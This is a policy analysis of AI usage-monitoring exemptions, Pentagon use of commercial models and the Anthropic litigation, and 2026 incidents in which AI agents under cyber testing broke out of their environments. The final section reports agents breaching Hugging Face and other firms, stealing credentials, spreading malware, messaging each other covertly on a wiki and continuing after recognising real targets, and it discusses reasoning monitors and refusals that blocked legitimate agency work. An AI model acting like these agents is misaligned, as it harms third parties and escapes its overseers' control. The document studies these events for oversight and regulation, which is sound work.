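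Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. According to its 2025 documentation, Microsoft could store prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and its staff could review flagged ones. Some customers could apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which removed the storage and human review. To qualify, they had to be working directly with a Microsoft account team and explain how they would use the models. Microsoft explained that some uses involve confidential or legally regulated data but carry little risk of misuse, and that the customer may have no right to let Microsoft examine the data. Filters still checked each request unless Microsoft separately agreed to loosen them.

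In 2025, Google could log a cloud customer's prompts if its classifiers detected something suspicious, but it exempted customers who paid by invoice. Invoicing was for established businesses with a record of regular spending, and everybody else had to ask to opt out. Paying by invoice may be a reasonable, if rough, proxy for low risk, because Google knows who those customers are. It is easy to check, but it also favours bigger customers.

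### Models on the user's own computer

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can then download the model and run it privately, and the developer can't monitor what they do with it. Nobody has to qualify or apply for this exemption. The reasons developers give for publishing weights include research, lower costs and privacy.

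The main remaining technical check is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which a skilled user can remove with further training. Criminal law still applies, but investigators may have no record to start from. De Mello Barreto observes that the provider could not get the evidence unless someone retrieved the user's device. People who rent computers to run the model are easier to trace, since the rental company at least knows who is paying.

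Open-weight models limit what monitoring of commercial models can achieve, because a hacker whom Anthropic bans can download one and use it instead. A fall in bans might then mean that attackers had moved rather than given up. The further downloadable models trail the best commercial ones, the more capability an attacker loses by switching. If the gap is small, strict monitoring mostly inconveniences the customers who stay.

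### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable. Security teams and life scientists can apply for the more permissive Mythos through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

In the previous versions, under the rules in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, a programmer could use Fable to find a weakness in a piece of software. If the programmer then asked for code to exploit it, a classifier passed the request to one of the weaker Opus models. A verified security company could ask Mythos for that code, perhaps to prove to a client that the weakness was serious. Approval was also limited by subject, so a biologist could get relaxed safeguards for biology while the others stayed in place.

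This exemption resembles the one that lets ambulances exceed the speed limit, because it depends on a job that sometimes requires what the rule forbids. Mythos users' data is still stored, since the 30-day retention rule covers both Mythos and Fable. When Anthropic offered some customers temporary zero retention this autumn, it listed only versions of Fable, though Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the change covered both. If Anthropic's list is right, the people who face the fewest blocks can't also avoid having their data stored, which is sensible if the aim is to match monitoring to risk.

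As at the NSA, vetting can't predict what an employee will do next year. Access to Mythos 5.1 also began with a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was working with the US government to add others. A hospital in Britain has the same need to find holes in its software as one in Ohio. The limit may reflect the difficulty of vetting foreign applicants, or it may reflect politics, but it doesn't measure how likely the hospital is to misuse the model. (Military and intelligence customers can have separate terms.)

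### The privacy case for less monitoring

Businesses have good reasons to keep AI companies' staff out of their conversations. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged advice, and a drug company's may contain safety reports that only trained people are supposed to see. Not storing conversations also avoids the risk that thieves will steal them or that lawyers will obtain them as evidence in a lawsuit.

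These reasons mainly concern who can read the records and where they are kept. They are weaker reasons for having no checks across requests, because software can run those checks without showing the text to anyone at the AI company. The alerts in Anthropic's new system, for example, contain no prompts or answers. But the software still has to read the conversations, and some customers may reasonably object to that too, since software can be hacked or later used for other purposes.

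Personal privacy is at least as strong a reason to limit monitoring as business confidentiality. De Mello Barreto notes that US courts have increasingly protected digital records that reveal a lot about a person's life, and that conversations with an AI model can expose intimate thoughts directly. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) warns that government scanning of people's chats with AI would limit political freedom. It also mentions arguments for restricting usage monitoring to businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries.

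Current practice is nearly the opposite. A hospital that uses Claude to summarise a patient's notes may be able to get zero retention, but if the patient describes the same symptoms in the Claude app at home, Anthropic stores the conversation. Part of the difference is that the hospital has legal duties the patient doesn't. But the information is equally private in both cases, so privacy has been applied unevenly as a reason for exemption. The EU's scanning proposal had a similar flaw, because it took account of professional secrets on closed networks but not in a patient's messages to a doctor.

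### Risk or commercial weight

Anthropic's reversal on data storage is the best public evidence of how these exceptions arise. OpenAI announced in August that it could keep offering zero retention, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' policies. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called Anthropic's rule requiring data logs a "big unforced error" because rivals had kept zero retention. Anthropic reversed the rule within three months of introducing it.

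Anthropic designed the replacement with more than 100 customers. Its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Consulting them was sensible, since they would have to operate the system and knew the rules on their own data. It also meant that some of the customers to be monitored helped decide how the monitoring would work.

The timing is harder to explain by risk. When Anthropic announced the new system, it wrote that "it is not sufficient to run automated analysis on each interaction separately" and then discard the data. But in the same announcement it gave eligible customers zero retention until the new system was ready, which meant their interactions would be analyzed separately and the data discarded. The public beta opened nearly three months later. Anthropic offered no new evidence that these customers were safe,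 and it said that some of the misuse it had seen involved credentials stolen from businesses.

The decision still has some justification. The temporary arrangement covers customers' own internal applications, Anthropic can withdraw it after misuse, and the classifiers keep running. A large bank has a security department, regulators and a strong interest in catching a thief on its network, so other checks partly replace Anthropic's. Anthropic may have judged the remaining risk to be small for a few months. The public can't verify that judgement, because Anthropic's description of the offer doesn't include the eligibility criteria.

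Larger customers are often safer too, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic grants zero retention based on risk or revenue. A bank is worth more to Anthropic than a two-person law firm, and it probably has better security. Comparing customers who differ only in size or only in safety would help separate the two explanations. If Anthropic decides based on risk, a small firm with sensitive work and good security should get zero retention about as easily as a bank, and a big customer with a poor record should lose it. If Anthropic decides based on revenue, spending should predict approval even among customers with similar security and uses.

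To let others test this, AI companies would need to publish the criteria for each exception and how many exceptions they approved, refused and withdrew, broken down by customer size and type of use. They could do this without naming anyone. Rates of confirmed misuse would help less, because companies can't look for patterns in the traffic of customers with zero retention. Some of these customers could let an independent auditor check a random sample of their traffic for a month, using the same software that scans everyone else's.

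For now, outsiders mostly learn about misuse from the companies' own reports, which cover cases the companies select. Stein and Dunlop complained in 2024 that the firms collecting the most data were the least monitored by regulators. The threat reports are about customers, and the public learns little from them about how a company's own staff use its models, including unreleased versions. Anthropic's log of its reviewers is a real safeguard against snooping, but Anthropic keeps the log itself, and only eligible organisations can ask to see their part of it.

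## Military and intelligence use of commercial AI models

Anthropic's reviewers can read a flagged chat from an ordinary subscriber, but the company cannot see what the US military asks Claude. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove Anthropic's last written limits on military use. The resulting dispute made hundreds of pages of contract records and court papers public.

### What a supplier can see and change

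Armed forces and intelligence agencies do secret work on classified networks, which are separate from the public internet. A supplier usually hands over a copy of its model, and the government or a cleared contractor runs it on one of these networks. The prompts and answers stay on the network, and the supplier's ordinary reviewers can't read them because they lack the required security clearance and work-related need.

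The most detailed public account of this arrangement is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has much weaker detection software than the public Claude. The software gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores. A government inspector with the right clearance could read them, but it is not public whether anyone does. Customers also agree by contract to a usage policy, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

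Anthropic can influence how a model is used before delivering it, because training affects which requests the model refuses. Refusals work even when the supplier can't see the request, but they can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

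After delivering a model, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. The company can train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before the Pentagon decides whether to install it. Cleared employees on site may learn more about how the military uses a model, but they depend on the customer to show them and can't share what they learn with uncleared colleagues.

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Bloomberg later asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. He said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

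### The 2025 contracts and the demand for "all lawful uses"

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to build prototypes for work such as logistics, intelligence analysis and combat (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025).

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of records on these deals, many of them heavily redacted. Besides supplying software, the companies agreed to brief officials on coming models, take part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, called the forecasting a conflict of interest. The companies probably know their models best, which is a reason to ask for their forecasts but not to rely on them alone.

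That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a portal for more than three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic's terms for the military already permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

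Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. It also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Hypothetically, if an analyst needed an hour to compile a profile of one person from purchased data, profiling ten million people would take about 5,000 working years. Software could make the same project practical without any change in the law.

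On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without its usage restrictions. The Pentagon was thus threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

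Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation on social media and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning, the official negotiating with Amodei emailed him about new contract language, writing "I think we are very close here".

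### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in California and in Washington, D.C., because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Early ruling | Suspended the measures, 26 March | Left the designation in place, 8 April |
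| Main ruling | Measures unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful, 25 September, by 2–1 |
| Central reason | The government was punishing public criticism | Judging this risk was the defense secretary's job |

Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech and had not given it a chance to respond first. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and she saw no sign that Anthropic would sabotage one. MeriTalk reports that her ruling also covered eight civilian agencies that had stopped using Anthropic's products. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier lawfully.

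The appeals court majority took the risk more seriously. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's conclusion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised. This fear concerns training, which is the main way Anthropic can still influence how its model behaves on a classified network.

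The Pentagon had also warned in its original memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government largely abandoned that argument in California, where it did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it had no such access. The fear that the model could be manipulated in advance is harder to dismiss, because tests can miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 100,000, testers who try 10,000 randomly chosen prompts have only about a 10% chance of seeing it.

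Any AI supplier could hide something in a model. In Judge Lin's view, Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it asked questions and argued in public. An Anthropic executive, for example, had asked a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Officials cited this question as a reason for distrust, although Amodei had confirmed that the company had no objection to that use. Other suppliers will be slower to ask questions if doing so can count against them.

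The government's conduct also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. According to news reports cited in the ruling, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably grant it. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude off its systems and out of its contractors' defence work.

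### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI's amended contract for classified networks is dated 27 February, the day the government banned Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". On 1 May the Pentagon announced wider agreements for these networks. DW counted seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, while The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* also included Oracle. The announcement described the permitted use as "lawful operational use".

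OpenAI described its terms in a blog post on 28 February. Google's are known mainly from a report in The Information in April.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | Not intended for mass domestic surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| Weapons | Not to direct autonomous weapons | Not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
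| Safety filters | OpenAI says it controls them | Google helps adjust them at the government's request |
| Supplier's veto over lawful operations | None described | Expressly none |

On paper, OpenAI kept more control. It said it would provide the model only through the cloud, run its own safeguards and keep employees with security clearances involved. The contract lets the military send OpenAI engineers to combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings", where they would help staff use the system. But engineers assigned to make the system work for the customer are not independent inspectors and may have little reason to look for misuse.

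OpenAI's limits also depend on existing law. The contract language it published bars the model from independently directing weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, but doesn't cover cases where neither does. Amodei, a competitor who had just lost the business, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. The public can't easily check who was right, because the government blacked out the contract's whole section on "System Oversight".

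The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI papers. This is weak evidence that the companies differ, because the government had not yet released the other suppliers' contracts for classified networks. Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026) reports that one supplier said its agreement requires human oversight in certain situations.

Before the May announcement, hundreds of Google employees urged the company to refuse classified work, partly because harmful uses could take place without their knowledge, the Miami Herald reported. A customer's promise not to do something is less useful to a supplier that cannot check whether the customer has kept it.

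### The "minimal refusal rates" document

One of the released documents, an updated OpenAI contract labelled P00003, contains a clause seeking a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was an early Pentagon draft, that it rejected the clause, and that the signed contract doesn't include it.

Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, gives reasons for doubt. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the released papers was marked as a draft. In a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon also confirmed to Biddle that the version with the clause was final. Hours later, after Biddle contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told him to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to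 investigate.

The two sides may have signed a later text with the same label, so the 6 February signature isn't conclusive. The lawyer's first answer is some evidence against OpenAI, though the lawyer could have checked the wrong file. A complete signed copy, with only the secret parts blacked out, would settle the matter.

In both accounts, the Pentagon wanted the clause. It could have had an innocent purpose, since military analysts often need to discuss weapons and attacks that a public chatbot is trained to avoid. But refusals are one of the few safeguards that work on a network the supplier can't see, and the word "minimal" doesn't distinguish needless refusals from justified ones. To reduce only the needless ones, a narrower clause could have listed the subjects on which the model should help.

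### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025, Microsoft learned from journalists how a military customer was using its cloud. That May, the company said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

On 6 August The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Much of the collection was in a data centre in the Netherlands. Microsoft owned the servers, so a classified network did not block its access, but it said its privacy commitments to customers prevented it from looking at their content.

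Microsoft hired outside lawyers, who examined its business records, such as accounts and emails, rather than the recordings. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft cut off some of these services because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Smith acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information Microsoft could not get.

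A supplier that can't read a spy agency's files may therefore still find signs of mass surveillance in how much data the agency stores and which services it pays for. Microsoft apparently didn't put those signs together until the press told it what to look for. Enforcing the contract ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance but may not have ended the surveillance itself, since the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first story.

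### Exclusions in AI law

Laws on AI mostly do not cover military and intelligence use. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private company. Because of the word "exclusively", if an army's system is later used for police work, the act applies to that use. A company that also sells its general-purpose model to the public in Europe still has duties for that model, but the act gives regulators no way to check what an army does with it.

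The EU AI Act's recitals justify exempting AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes on the grounds that national security is each member state's own responsibility under the EU treaties, and that international law is the more appropriate framework for military force. The second reason applies better to combat than to an intelligence service analysing data on its own country's residents. The laws of war restrict whom an army may attack, but they don't require it to report to an outside regulator on how it uses AI.

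The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which the United States and Israel both signed in 2024, treats national defence and national security differently. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. It also lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. But a country that does so doesn't have to submit those activities to the treaty's oversight.

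In the United States, a White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. It doesn't apply to national security systems, a legal category based on a system's task rather than the department using it. The category includes systems for intelligence, military command and weapons, but not routine ones for jobs such as payroll.

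The Biden administration wrote separate rules for AI in national security systems in October 2024, including a ban on removing human control from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The rules show that governments can regulate AI in classified work without disclosing that work. But the president issued them, not Congress, so a later president can rewrite them.

All three exclusions come from governments that benefit from them, and the stated reasons don't rule out a cleared inspector from outside the agency.

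### Who should decide on lawful uses

The Pentagon's central argument is that in a democracy, the elected president and Congress should decide how the military uses AI, rather than the unelected head of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump, argues that if a supplier controls the lawful uses of an important tool, the military can't be sure it can rely on that tool.

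This kind of uncertainty could be dangerous. A Pentagon official testified that, in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Officers shouldn't have to wait for a company's legal department during a missile attack. Judge Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations, and Amodei publicly accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

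A company can refuse to sell a product for one purpose without overruling the government, as long as the government can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and he was proved right within days, when OpenAI signed a contract. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch. The argument that a refusal overrules the government would be stronger if only one company could supply an essential model, or if a company accepted the work and then secretly sabotaged it.

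Competition also makes suppliers a weak check on military use, so relying on them to protect the public would be unwise. The Pentagon can reward the company that sets the fewest conditions. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), nine AI firms together had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for Pentagon work in the last fiscal year. OpenAI banned military uses until 2024, and Google dropped a similar promise on weapons and surveillance in 2025.

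The democratic argument is a good reason not to give suppliers the final word, but it assumes that elected representatives and courts can find out what the military does. Limiting an agency to lawful uses means little if its own lawyers decide what is lawful and nobody else sees the facts.

### Inspectors general, courts and Congress

The Pentagon's inspector general has staff with the security clearances to examine secret programmes, as the audit of the NSA's administrators showed. The audit came three years after Edward Snowden's leak, so it was better suited to finding a bad practice than to stopping a bad operation. The defense secretary can block an audit to protect national security, though the inspector general must then tell Congress. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. A judge later ruled that the dismissals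 broke the law but didn't reinstate the inspectors general.

The Pentagon has also weakened some of its internal checks. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* reports sharp cuts to the testing of major weapons and to work on assessing risks to civilians. It also questions whether the Pentagon can always get enough data from suppliers to monitor their systems. When it can't, the supplier's trade secrets keep the Pentagon from seeing how a model works, in addition to the military secrecy that already hides how people use it.

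Courts can force the government to disclose information once someone sues. Anthropic's lawsuit made the government give its reasons, and The Intercept's obtained the contracts. Both plaintiffs knew what the government had refused them or taken away, but people under secret surveillance usually don't know they are being watched. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was intercepting their communications or was certain to do so.

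A special court reviews some intelligence surveillance in secret, but its approval isn't needed for everything an AI model might analyse. American agencies have bought phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and mass analysis of such data was one of the uses that worried Anthropic. Foreigners abroad have even less protection. An Iranian family, for example, would have little chance of finding out through an American court whether Claude had helped select a target.

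Congress has the widest powers. Its armed services and intelligence committees can hear classified evidence, call officials to testify and withhold funding. How well this works depends on what the Pentagon tells them. Section 3252 requires the defense secretary to explain to Congress which milder measures he considered before excluding a supplier. Hegseth sent six identical letters about Anthropic, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that none contained this explanation.

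OpenAI's original $200 million deal was an "other transaction" agreement, a type of contract exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes an expert who warns that such agreements make favouritism easier. They also let the military buy new technology faster, which is why Congress created them. Speed is a fair reason to require less paperwork before a purchase, but it doesn't explain why there is less scrutiny afterwards.

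These checks cover decisions about contracts and spending more easily than the daily use of a model. An inspector general or a committee could ask to see Claude Gov's risk scores, or similar records from its successors, but the public can't tell whether either has asked.

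## AI agents that escaped tests in 2026 and the EU's research exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts military systems and much research and testing. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) The European Commission now has to decide whether the act covers damage a model does during a test.

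### What the companies disclosed

Both companies were measuring how well their models could hack. They gave the models puzzles in test environments that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. They also left off the filters that stop customers from using the models for attacks, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do.

OpenAI's models escaped the test and, from 10 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of the platform's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. An earlier notice from OpenAI (2026) adds that the models got into four accounts on other services. Hugging Face found no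 sign that they had tampered with the software it distributes or copied databases in bulk. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that these findings cover only the systems and logs Hugging Face examined.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes breaches at three organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company whose credentials it stole. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

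Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but nobody had properly sealed the environment, so "escape" describes OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. The research model and Opus 4.7 both recognised that their targets were real, but only the research model then stopped.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When the breaches happened | July | From April |
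| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, which announced a breach on 16 July | Anthropic, on 23–24 July |
| When the company identified its own role | 20 July | 24 July |
| When it told the victims | By 21 July | From 27 July |
| When it told the public | 21 July | 30 July |

An OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related fault in early July did not realise how serious the problem was. OpenAI already monitored most of its staff's coding agents with software that reads the models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run the software on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

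The need to measure a model's full ability is a good reason to remove filters that block its actions, but it doesn't explain why there was no monitor. A monitor could have watched the models without interfering.

Anthropic checked its records only after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six, or about one in 23,500, had led to breaches. None of the three victims had noticed them.

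### What brings a model under the act

The AI Act works much like a product safety law, so most of its duties start when a company releases something. "Placing on the market" means making an AI system or model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. Under Article 3(11), "putting into service" means supplying an AI system for its first use in the EU, either to a customer or "for own use". An AI system is the working tool built around a model.

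If an AI company's engineers in Dublin start using an unreleased model to write the company's software, the company has arguably put a system into service without selling anything. If only its engineers in San Francisco use the model, the company probably hasn't done so, because the definition covers use in the Union.

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before their release.

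The research exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system in its intended role, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool. The phrase doesn't fit well when an agent escapes a test and attacks a third party.

The act's duties on general-purpose models apply only to models placed on the market. Under Recital 97, a model that never leaves the company still counts as placed on the market if the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

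The recital then makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Courts use recitals to interpret EU laws, but a recital can't create a duty that the articles don't contain.

### Whether the act covers a model under test

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, read these provisions as covering much of what AI companies do with their own models. On their reading, Article 2(6) exempts only systems made for science, such as a model that researchers train to misbehave in order to study it, and would not exempt a model that speeds up commercial development. A model that does real work inside a company also usually needs tools and access to the company's computers. Those additions turn it into a system, and under Recital 97 the Act then covers the model as well.

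This argument is fairly persuasive for internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model for real work. A company might invoke the recital's exception for internal processes, but it would struggle to argue that building its next product isn't essential to its business.

The reading offers much less basis for applying the act to a model under test, because Kwon and Casper accept that Article 2(8) excludes the stage before any deployment, internal or external. OpenAI describes the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach as a research prototype that it never meant to release. If OpenAI's staff weren't also using the prototype for ordinary work, it was probably outside the act at the time of the breach.

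Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, published by the think tank cep, Küsters argues that the duty to report serious incidents also applies only to models on the market, which left OpenAI with no clear channel for reporting this one.

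The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers of advanced models have duties from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. The act gives this some support. Under its recitals, developers should evaluate the most powerful models before release. Article 52 also requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed a set amount of training computation, and the developer may learn this before training ends. These rules would have little effect if the act did not apply before release. Sceptics can answer that the rules concern preparation for a release, and that OpenAI never planned to release its prototype.

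A Commission official told Euronews, more narrowly, that the Commission would not enforce the act during testing, but that the act would apply once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Euronews reported that the Hugging Face breach affected customers in the EU and that the Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

That policy is sensible but hard to find in the text, since causing harm doesn't by itself bring a system under the act. Nobody supplied the agent to Hugging Face, and breaking into the platform was not its intended purpose. The act covers some foreign systems whose output people use in the Union, but being attacked by a system isn't using its output in any ordinary sense.

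The Commission's case is probably strongest for models that were already products, because an exclusion for work before release doesn't naturally cover a model on sale. OpenAI writes that the breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which implies that Sol was already released. Anthropic has also offered Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 to customers, but it doesn't date each test run, so some runs may have come before release.

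Oddly, this argument would make the act hardest to apply to OpenAI's prototype, which did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Sol's agents played a smaller part, repeating one of the break-in methods and making the private test data public.

### What the Code of Practice asks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet the AI Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. The relevant parts here cover models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones.

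Signatories promise to assess and reduce risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development. They must re-evaluate a model after certain changes, such as added computing power or new tools. They also promise to report serious incidents throughout the model's life. The deadlines are five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that companies must record possible warning signs as they appear, because this information is easily lost before anyone recognises an incident.

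The code's most detailed document is the model report, which describes a model's capabilities and test results. A company must give this report to the Commission's AI Office only when it places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper point out that for a model that stays inside the company, the AI Office mainly receives a general description of the company's safety procedures.

The tie to market release follows from the act, because the code can explain the duties that come with marketing a model but can't impose them on a model the act leaves out. The tie is also practical, because a model report gives the reasons a model is safe enough to release, and a finished model is easier to describe than one that training changes every day.

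The practical reason for the research exemption is weaker for a short notice, which wouldn't need rewriting every day. A developer could use it to tell the AI Office that it has a powerful unreleased model, what dangerous tests it plans and how it will contain them.

Incident reports have a different weakness, which is that a company can report only the incidents it notices. Anthropic's earliest breach went undetected for about three months, so a five-day reporting deadline could not have started until then. In another case, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had spent two months messaging each other on an abandoned German wiki, leaving about 18,000 posts. OpenAI later filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when the report arrived.

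The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to report an incident from May, in which its models left a test and reached RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Soares says the act required OpenAI to report it. If the Commission agrees, it already thinks the act covers at least some failures during testing.

### From information requests to possible investigations

The AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face breach. It can demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported in July that the unit receiving these powers had 36 staff.

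The duties had applied since August 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic may argue that the Commission can't fine them for events that happened before it could enforce those duties.

By 21 September the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information, asking how companies secure their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. According to the European Commission, the act's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts held a special meeting on 9 October on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told the panel that the requests had gone to leading developers around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

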